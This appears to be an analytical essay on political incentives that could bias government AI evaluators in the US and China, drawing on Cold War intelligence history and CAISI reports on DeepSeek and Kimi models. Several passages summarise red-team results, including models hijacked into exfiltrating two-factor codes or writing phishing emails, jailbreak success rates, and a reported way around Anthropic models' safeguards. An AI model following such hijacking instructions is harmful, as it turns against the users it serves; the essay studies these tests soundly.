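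This count comes mainly from NIST's list of CAISI's updates up to early May 2026. The list omits CAISI's report on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, so it may also omit something on an American model. Still, two is very few compared with the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI said it had completed by May. The list shows nothing on American models from the eleven months after Lutnick gave the office its new role. Since September 2025, CAISI has published at least five reports on Chinese models, one jointly with UK AISI.

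American models do appear in those reports for comparison. In CAISI's July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. CAISI presented the gap as a sign that the Chinese model was behind. It could as easily have presented it as a warning about the American model, which was much better at building attacks once CAISI had switched off the model's outer filters.

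CAISI has also found flaws in American products, though others made them public. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI and its British counterpart had tested its safeguards and products, and CyberScoop reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities. This counts against the idea that CAISI avoids looking for domestic flaws. But OpenAI chose to publish the account, and presented it as an example of cooperation making its products safer. A flaw presented that way does a developer little harm, so the episode doesn't show whether CAISI would publish a serious flaw over a developer's objection.

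The silence about closed American models may simply reflect the terms of access. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But they did not rule it out, since both 2024 evaluations came out after the agreements were signed.

CAISI can test American open-weight models without anyone's consent, so confidentiality cannot explain the lack of reports on them. It used one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, as a comparison in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, but NIST lists no separate assessment of that model. The most likely explanation is that the administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models and gave it no similar instruction for American ones. If so, the staff may have been even-handed in every test they ran.

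### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's summary, and named Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

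The order's text in the Federal Register contains no such instruction. Under the order, officials are to share the results of the classified hacking tests with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, accepted the security concerns in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026). Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick in August asking him to justify the block. Both letters cite press reports, so neither independently confirms the halt. In November, however, the Associated Press reported as fact that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

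CAISI had apparently published no full evaluation of an American model since December 2024, so the halt had hardly any such work to stop and is weak evidence of softening toward American developers. It was more of a threat to the reports on Chinese models, two of which came out in July anyway. Khanna complained that CAISI's latest reports no longer covered Chinese propaganda and censorship. An administration that wanted only to make American developers look good would have had good reason to keep that material in.

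Security is a plausible motive for the halt. The Journal linked it to fears that criminals could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A report that explains how to get a model to attack a browser helps attackers until someone fixes the problem, and Cairncross's job is to defend computer systems, not to promote the AI industry. Security is a weaker reason to withhold summary scores. The July report on GLM-5.2 included hacking scores for three American models, so whoever approved it evidently didn't think they were too dangerous to publish.

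Another possibility is that CAISI lost its say because stronger offices wanted to handle AI themselves, and American developers benefited by accident. The Journal reported that some officials thought the order assigned CAISI's work to a new group. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who should lead the administration's response to AI.

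The halt is therefore weak evidence of a wish to protect developers, but stronger evidence that officials outside CAISI can decide what the public learns from its tests. Those officials could use that power to hide a domestic failure.

### Why testers might be tough instead

Testers can also gain from finding danger. The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to enlarge their budgets. An office that declares every model safe has a weak case for more money. In late June 2026, a House committee considered a bill that would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, and a broader draft would authorize $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that "some scary thing" could create sudden interest in expanding the office.

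A tester that wants a bigger budget may tailor its reports to whoever controls its funding. A frightened Congress might reward an alarming report about an American model. The White House might not, and the Associated Press noted an argument that moving CAISI closer to President Trump could bring it more funding. Both should welcome a warning about a Chinese model, which gives the tester a reason to look for danger abroad first.

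Professional pride also discourages testers from softening their findings. Researchers who join a testing office from AI companies' safety teams want their former colleagues to respect their work, and missing an obvious flaw would embarrass them. They are more likely to be embarrassed when another team, such as UK AISI, tests the same model and could report the flaw.

### When the government turns on a domestic company

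The strongest evidence against a simple bias toward domestic developers is the administration's treatment of Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label that treats it as a threat to national security.

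A second dispute began in June. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the administration that it had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. On June 12 Lutnick imposed export controls so broad that Anthropic had to take both models offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives the fullest account, much of it from an unnamed US official. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. The official said that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's changes inadequate and that the company made more. The models returned on July 1.

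A government official said CAISI had found the first set of fixes inadequate, which a tester that always went easy on American companies would not have done. But the official worked for the same government that had imposed the controls, and the finding helped to justify them. CAISI has published no report of these tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was being strict or trying to help the government.

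Accounts of the motive also conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributed the controls to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. A White House official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. Cybersecurity experts disputed the alarm in an open letter, writing that other leading models had the same weakness.

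If the experts were right, the government treated one company harshly for a flaw that its competitors shared. This would be favoritism among domestic firms, which may not show up in a measure of national bias. Suppose a tester understates the risk of three American developers' models by six points each and overstates a fourth developer's by 18. Its average error on domestic models is zero, so if it reports foreign models accurately, its national bias is also zero, even though it treated the fourth developer unfairly. To detect this, critics would have to apply the swap test within one country and ask whether the same jailbreak in a competitor's model would have led to the same verdict.

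The evidence for favoritism is incomplete. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, so Anthropic was not the only company affected. Anthropic's models may have posed a greater danger than their competitors' even if they shared the same weakness, because a jailbreak matters more in a model better at hacking. Transformer reported that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision to impose the controls, so any favoritism may have come from politicians rather than testers.

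Even so, political control fits CAISI's record better than a general bias toward industry does. If that is the explanation, the public should hear little about American models, and when the administration quarrels with a developer, the tester's findings should tend to support the administration. The tester would then be most likely to soften its findings about companies the administration favors, and a company that fell out of favor could quickly lose that protection.

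### State laboratories in China

The conflict of interest can be more direct in China than at CAISI, which has no model of its own, because some state-backed Chinese institutes test models they built themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, develops the Intern family of models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and national governments support, has built large models and runs an evaluation platform called FlagEval. When such an institute ranks models, a harsh test can lower its own model's rank, and the researchers who choose the test may work in the same building as those who trained the model.

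The Chinese government has at least as large a stake in its AI developers' success as the US government has in its own, since Chinese leaders treat AI as a national priority. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the testing institute CAICT, is also responsible for developing the industry. Chinese developers get less leverage from controlling access to their models than American developers do, because anyone can download the weights of many leading Chinese models.

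Outsiders know much less about pressure on Chinese testers. CAISI's troubles became public through leaks to reporters and letters from members of Congress, including one from the president's party. Chinese officials and legislators rarely discuss such disputes publicly, so the lack of similar reports from China is not evidence that its testers are more independent.

The Chinese government can also be hard on domestic companies. Regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares in 2020 and ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi in 2021. The internet regulator's strictest demands on chatbots concern political content, so a tester who was lenient about it would annoy the government. If Chinese testers follow the government's priorities, they would probably be strict about forbidden speech and have more room to be lenient about hacking or biological weapons.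 They would also have a reason to be lenient about those risks, since a damaging report could hurt exports and help foreign politicians who want to ban Chinese models.

A tester might also favor developers from its own city. Shanghai's government backs a laboratory that builds models and wants the city's AI companies, such as MiniMax and StepFun, to do well. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are based in Beijing, and DeepSeek in Hangzhou. A laboratory in Shanghai might therefore lose little by reporting a flaw in a model from another Chinese city.

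## Why a government tester might be harsh on a rival's models

Officials who want export controls, a ban or a bigger budget need evidence that a rival's technology is dangerous, and those who oversee a testing office can order tests that might supply it. A tester who misses a real danger may face a congressional hearing, while few people notice when a warning turns out to be exaggerated. The foreign developer also has no voters or senators to complain on its behalf. These conditions, each at least partly present in American politics in 2026, suggest that a government tester will make its findings on a rival's models harsher. But the same officials also like to hear that the rival is behind, which makes some findings milder.

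### Threat inflation

Political scientists have studied this suspicion mostly in military intelligence. Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* quotes the definition by Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, in which threat inflation is an attempt by elites to create more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. The difficulty is knowing what a disinterested analyst would have concluded. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offered four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution:

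- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- They assume the worst on one question after another, even when the questions have little to do with each other.
- They hold alarming evidence to a lower standard than reassuring evidence.
- They are circular. For example, someone might cite a developer's ties to Beijing as proof of a hidden backdoor, and the backdoor as proof of the ties.

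Kaufmann studied the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The White House released part of an intelligence estimate in October 2002 but kept 40 caveats and dissents secret. The government also paid for information from defectors linked to an exile group that stood to gain from Saddam Hussein's overthrow. When intelligence analysts called these sources unreliable, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld set up a separate office that was willing to vouch for them. Officials could do the same with AI tests by cutting the caveats from a summary or taking the question to a friendlier tester.

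Kaufmann blamed top officials, not mistakes by the intelligence agencies. But in July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the analysts themselves had overstated the evidence on Iraq's weapons, and it found no sign that officials had pressured them to change their judgments. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, so they had an honest reason to favor higher estimates afterward.

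Scholars also disagree about why the exaggeration worked. In *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), Cramer emphasized a kind of patriotism that silenced opponents, and argued that neither the president's powers nor public fear after the September 11 attacks explains it. *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), edited by Thrall and Cramer, compares explanations from realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism (the study of how shared ideas shape policy), and finds no clear consensus. In AI testing, a tester's findings should follow its bosses' plans if domestic politics is the cause, and a more independent office should exaggerate less. Independence will help less if the cause is psychological, because testers may then exaggerate even when nobody gains from it.

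In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) distinguishes people who knowingly exaggerate a threat from those who sincerely believe it is huge and appeal to fear to get something done. Rosenberg concedes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing someone's intentions. A warning that led a government to prevent the harm can also look exaggerated in hindsight.

### The demand for findings on Chinese models

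In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. American frontier models are also to be tested, for national security risks, but in partnership with their developers, and that instruction does not mention publication. The plan also applies a political test to American models by having federal agencies buy only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", but a model could fail that test without any public report.

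The greatest risk of bias is in the words "as appropriate", which let officials decide whether the public hears about a clean result.

The Commerce Department houses both CAISI and the export-control bureau. Under the plan, the department is also to develop new export controls on parts for chipmaking machines, improve enforcement of the existing chip controls, and assemble packages of American chips, models and software for sale abroad. Bad news about Chinese AI would help with this work, so the secretary has several reasons to welcome a harsh report on a Chinese model. However, no public evidence shows export-control officials asking CAISI for a particular result.

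Outside groups want more of these reports, and faster. The most detailed proposal is in *Red Lines* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Commerce would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release by at least seven Chinese developers, covering at least agent hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Officials would get any classified findings within 96 hours. CNAS asked Congress for at least $10–20 million a year for this work, as much as or more than CAISI's whole annual appropriation. CNAS also favors tighter export controls and argues that the government cannot calibrate them well without better analysis. This gives it a good reason to want accurate tests, because exaggerated results would lead to badly calibrated controls.

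The proposal's three-day deadline could create a bias whatever the testers' motives. CAISI finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release. Testers can often find a working jailbreak quickly, but getting a model to show its full ability on long hacking tasks takes more time. A report written in three days would therefore probably identify weak safeguards but understate the model's hacking ability. Because the proposal sets no such deadline for American models, the deadline would cause these errors only in reports on rivals' models.

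CNAS alleges the opposite bias. It argues that Western researchers' fixation on American models has inflated the perceived threat from American technology and spared Chinese developers scrutiny. In June 2026, CNAS wrote that UK AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications, though UK AISI has since published results on several. The complaint has some merit, but the same reasoning counts against CAISI, whose full public evaluations since 2025 have all been of Chinese models.

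Advocates quickly put the findings to use. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), by the CNAS report's author, cited CAISI's results on weak safeguards and called for direct action to "degrade China's AI developers". In China, the introduction to Huxiu's translation of the CNAS report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), described the report's list of security threats as material for lobbying the American state to suppress China, but did not dispute any particular test result. An advocate's purpose is a reason to check a finding, but does not make it false.

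Congress is another audience for a government tester's findings about rival models. In September 2026 it advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation, announced in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and evaluating Chinese models systematically.

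The chairmen relied partly on the government's own tests. The report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee cites a NIST finding that a model from Z.ai (which the report calls Zhipu) was the best open-weight model at hacking so far. The chairmen used this finding to argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. The testers had supplied evidence for restrictions, and the chairmen asked for more tests of the same kind. If the finding is accurate, this is how evidence should inform policy, but testers can also see which findings Congress quotes and learn which ones may bring in funding.

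Democrats want such findings too, as Khanna showed when he complained that material on propaganda was missing. So a tester who wanted to please Congress would gain little by waiting for the other party to take over.

### What a mistake costs the tester

Rosenberg argues that politicians usually suffer more for underestimating a threat than for overestimating it, and that officials suffer more for spending too little on a danger than for spending too much. One exception came in 2012, when President Obama mocked Mitt Romney in a debate for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat, and Romney's claim hurt him politically.

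A little arithmetic shows what unequal penalties do. Let M be what a missed danger costs the tester and F what a false alarm costs. A tester who wants to keep the expected cost low will issue a warning whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds

p* = F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad for the tester as a false alarm, the tester will warn about any model with more than a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. This makes it equally cautious about American and Chinese models. Bias appears when the harm a false alarm does to the tester depends on who made the model. Suppose a false alarm about an American model brings calls from senators and a loss of access, and so is as bad for the tester as a miss. The threshold for American models then rises to 50 per cent. The tester will warn about a Chinese model with a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous but give a clean report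 to an American model with the same chance.

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether anyone in the United States will defend a Chinese model. Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* explains that people seldom organize against exaggerated threats because a few groups gain a lot from the resulting policies, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. Chinese AI fits this pattern only partly, because some American companies have a lot to lose. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor all use Chinese models. In July 2026, 25 companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, told Axios that people should use excellent open-source models.

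Just Security points out that the companies' letter does not mention China. The signatories defended open models in general, perhaps because defending Chinese ones would have been awkward. Kaufmann described a similar pressure before the Iraq war, when politicians, the press and most public intellectuals could not risk looking soft on national security. An exaggerated finding about a Chinese model would probably meet less resistance than an equally exaggerated one about an American model.

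A tester that exaggerates the risks of a rival's open-weight model could still get caught, because outsiders can repeat public tests on it. The public could not inspect the suspected weapons sites before the Iraq war. The risk of exposure discourages false alarms, though less when the benchmarks are private.

The same reasoning applies to Chinese testers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so few Chinese companies would openly complain about an exaggerated warning. But Chinese officials also have less to gain from such a warning, because a ban would change little.

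### The wish to be ahead

Officials who warn about a rival's models also like to announce that their own country is winning, as Lutnick did over DeepSeek, so they have a reason to understate the rival's abilities too. A finding can suit several policies at once, including opposite ones:

| Finding about the rival's models | Policies it can support |
|---|---|
| Far behind, with a steady or growing gap | Keep export controls because they work; buy domestic models |
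| Close behind or catching up | Tighten export controls because they leak, or drop them because they failed; subsidize domestic developers |
| Weak safeguards | Bans, limits on government purchases, public warnings |
| Strong safeguards | Let companies choose for themselves |

Advocates have cited similar estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in support of different policies. In a submission to the government, the think tank IAPS (2025) put leading Chinese models about six months behind and blamed their rapid progress on insufficient earlier export controls. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood testified to the House China committee that the gap was about seven months and recommended well-resourced new AI offices in the government. In July, the American and British testers judged Kimi K3 roughly six months behind in hacking. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cited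 their result and argued for cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power.

Others can cite a lag as proof that the controls already work. CNAS warns that people may read a steady or growing American lead as a policy success even while Chinese models become more dangerous. Testing a model can't show whether the controls work, because it can't measure how far behind Chinese developers would be without them. Without controls, a seven-month gap might have been two months, or still seven.

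Interested parties outside government also produce estimates. Chow (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. The article discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper. The government testers' six-month estimate covered only hacking, so both could be right.

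Testers who estimate the capability gap between American and Chinese models face pressure both to overstate and to understate it, and some of that pressure may cancel out. The pressure on safeguard findings is more one-sided, because hardly anyone in the American government gains from a report that a Chinese model reliably refuses to help criminals. If political demand biases CAISI's work, overly harsh findings should therefore be more common on safeguards than on capabilities.

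### The bomber and missile gaps

Cold War intelligence is a better test of these incentives than current politics because the true Soviet numbers eventually became known, and several agencies with different interests had estimated the same quantities. *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (Cavanaugh, 2007) lists early estimates of the Soviet threat as a case of threat inflation, alongside Vietnam and Iraq.

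American fear of a bomber gap began with a Moscow air show in July 1955. The Soviet air force flew its new Bison bombers past the spectators and apparently sent some of the same planes around again, so American observers counted more bombers than existed. In 1956 US intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers by about 1960, but it ended the decade with fewer than 200. US Air Force intelligence favored high figures, and the Air Force wanted more bombers of its own. Congress gave it about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

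In July 1956 the CIA's new U-2 spy planes flew over nine Soviet bomber bases, and their photographs showed no Bisons. CIA analysts also studied the output of Soviet aircraft factories, and the mistaken estimates came down over the next two years.

By then a second scare had started. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. An August 1958 national estimate concluded that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. In an August 1960 estimate, the agencies disagreed openly. The Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, the CIA about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50, but the actual number was four.

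The order of these estimates matches the agencies' interests. The Air Force ran the American bombers and long-range missiles and would get most of the money for closing a gap, while the Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget. But the Army and Navy, which had a reason to estimate low, still overestimated by a factor of 12, and the Air Force's figure was only four times theirs. Ignorance must therefore have caused a good part of the error. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made it worse by boasting about missiles he did not have.

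American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960, and this new evidence again settled the matter. By September 1961 most of the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but Air Force intelligence kept to a higher number. This is better evidence of bias than its original error, because by then it had seen the same photographs as the other agencies.

Eisenhower kept the U-2 evidence against the missile gap secret, so the public learned the truth late, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Accurate AI tests could leave voters similarly misinformed if the results stay classified, because politicians could keep repeating the old estimate after officials had corrected their beliefs.

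### Rivals that Washington underestimated

American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. On September 20, when the results of tests on the bomb's radioactive dust had not yet reached all its analysts, the CIA still gave 1953 as the most probable date. The agency was two years old and could have used an alarming forecast to argue for more money, yet the date it predicted was too late. It had overestimated how much a shortage of uranium would slow the Soviet program.

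In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s with the later totals and found that most were too low. Embarrassment over the earlier missile gap estimates, which were too high, may have made analysts cautious. Low forecasts also suited Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who was trying to limit the number of American missiles.

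These cases count against a general rule that governments exaggerate their rivals' strength. The error in 1949 was to underrate a rival's ability to catch up, and a tester who has found several Chinese models to be behind could make the same mistake about the next one. According to Chow, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead in AI when the first American controls on advanced chips took effect in October 2022. By early 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, people were measuring the lead in months. The experts may have been right and Chinese developers caught up quickly, or the lead may never have been that large.

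## What US government tests of Chinese models found

Outsiders can look for the effects of these incentives in what CAISI published. If political demand shaped its work, harsh findings should be most common on safeguards, while findings on capabilities could be skewed in either direction. Four reports from September 2025 to July 2026 cover two generations of DeepSeek models and two of Moonshot AI's Kimi models. CAISI wrote the last one with UK AISI. Disputes about the reports are mostly about CAISI's choices, such as which American models it used for comparison and which tests it kept private.

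### Hijacking and jailbreaks in DeepSeek's 2025 models

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published results from 19 benchmarks for three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights itself. The capability gaps were widest in hacking and software. GPT-5 solved 74 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and V3.1 solved 40 per cent.

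In the hijacking tests, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. A ratio doesn't show the size of the gap, since 12 per cent against 1 per cent and 60 per cent against 5 per cent are both twelvefold differences, but here the rates were also far apart. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for American models. V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The jailbreak gap, 94 per cent against 8 per cent, is also much too large to be due to chance.

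The choice of comparison models could still have exaggerated the gap between DeepSeek and the American models. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a political hit piece and complained that CAISI had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, which generally have fewer safeguards than closed ones. Hartford builds models that refuse very little, and so has a stake in the argument. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which Hartford describes as very easy to jailbreak. But in its public summary CAISI gave only an average for the American models and did not specify whether it included gpt-oss. Ticong put the American models' jailbreak rates at 5 to 12 per cent. If gpt-oss was among them, open weights alone cannot explain DeepSeek's result. And if CAISI left the closed models' outer filters on, as it did when it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards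 in 2026, the filters account for some of the gap.

The choice of models to compare mattered even more for capabilities. CAISI compared the best American model with the best DeepSeek model, which is a natural way to find out who leads. DeepSeek's V3.1 trailed GPT-5 on all eight of the scores that CAISI reprinted in December. But it beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six, losing to gpt-oss only on the two hacking tests. A company that wanted a model it could download would have had good reason to consider DeepSeek's more capable for most work.

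CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less than V3.1 for similar performance. The model was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Hartford objected that CAISI had given no method for this claim. But according to Daily Security Review, CAISI compared V3.1 with a smaller American model in the same performance class, explained the choice and acknowledged its limits.

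### What officials made of the results

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the report as a victory. He said that American AI was dominant, that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In a post on X quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025), he added that letting adversaries control AI "poses serious risks to our security".

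CAISI's own text was more careful. In disclaimers quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*, CAISI wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements were "known to have methodological limitations".

Lutnick's conclusions went further than the tests could support. CAISI tested three models from one Chinese company, which is little evidence about foreign AI in general. It ran them on hardware that DeepSeek didn't control, so the results showed weak safeguards but did not show that China controlled anyone's AI. Hartford pointed out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or of data leaving a user's machine. The phrase "trailing far behind" fits the hacking scores but not the scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, where V3.1 scored 89.0 per cent and GPT-5 scored 89.8.

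The summary that CAISI published with the report was not neutral either. Its headline used the words "Shortcomings and Risks", and it listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, although downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI's pages on the three later tests have plain titles and no statement from the secretary.

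### Kimi K2 Thinking and the party narratives

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results on December 12. It called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That description fits CAISI's own table poorly, because Kimi had improved most in those two areas. The two models tied on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, Kimi scored 50.5 per cent and V3.1 scored 36.7. Kimi also scored about seven points higher than V3.1 on each of two mathematics contests, and on one of them it beat all the American models in the table.

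This may just be a badly written sentence. If it reflects a bias, the bias was toward understating a rival's abilities rather than exaggerating the threat. But CAISI used GPT-5 and Opus 4 for comparison, which it described as older models, and newer American models would probably have widened the gap.

The Kimi report also included results on political content. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI had tested DeepSeek with 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and checked the replies for misleading Communist Party narratives. Ticong reported that V3.1 echoed these narratives in 5 per cent of its English replies and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI's headline figure of four times as many narratives therefore came from fairly low rates, and V3.1's rate in English was only two or three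 points higher than the American models'.

With a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. It called the model highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in the other three languages. A tester trying to frighten American buyers would be unlikely to report that the model was relatively uncensored in English.

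CAISI measured party narratives because the AI Action Plan told it to. Hartford fairly objected that nobody had tested American models for American bias.

Outside researchers have confirmed that DeepSeek's models avoid criticism of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Ten models treated these claims much like any other political topic. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of ordinary political requests but only 18 per cent of those critical of China, and V4 Pro's rate fell by 55 percentage points.

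The size of the effect depends on the setup, though. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 questions on China-sensitive topics and measured how much each model's answers differed from those of a baseline group. DeepSeek-R1 stood out in every category, but a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. Most of the baseline models were Western, and a different baseline might have changed the result. CAISI found the narratives in weights it ran itself, so it is hard to explain why Amazon's copy did not stand out.

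### How CAISI arrived at eight months

In its May 1 report, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used the item response method to fit an ability score for each of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 points, similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI also fitted separate trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models, and the lines were roughly eight months apart.

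A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro has little effect on this estimate. GPT-5.5, a leading American model released in the same month as V4 Pro, scored 1,260. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, or about 58 points a month. The 28-point margin of error therefore equals about half a month of progress. The choice of tests matters much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as two-month-old American models.

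CAISI had changed its own tests since 2025. Five of the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro table had been part of the first DeepSeek evaluation, and four were new:

| Benchmark | In the 2025 tests? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
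| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| FrontierScience (science) | No | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of about 4 points on the five older benchmarks and 28 points on the four new ones. The difference looks suspicious, as if CAISI had sought out tests that Chinese models fail. CAISI said it had committed to the benchmarks in advance and had not picked them by their results, but outsiders seem to have no other evidence of this.

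The table is better evidence that the new tests were fair. GPT-5.5 scored at least 96 per cent on four of the five older tests, which left little room for any gap to show. The new tests also separated the American models from one another, with Opus 4.6 scoring 16 to 25 points below GPT-5.5 on three of them. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model that scored slightly below V4 Pro on the older tests, scored about the same as V4 Pro on the new ones. If the new tests had been unfair to Chinese models in particular, GPT-5.4 mini should have scored well above V4 Pro on them.

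CAISI used non-public tests on the grounds that their questions could not have leaked into training data. Of the three tests with the biggest gaps, only PortBench is both private and CAISI's own. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the questions for ARC-AGI-2. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the tasks. Other evaluators' tests have also shown long lags. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* pointed out that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, did worse on ARC-AGI-2 than Grok 4, an American model from July 2025. Tests by the evaluation group METR put Kimi K2 Thinking on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then about nine months old.

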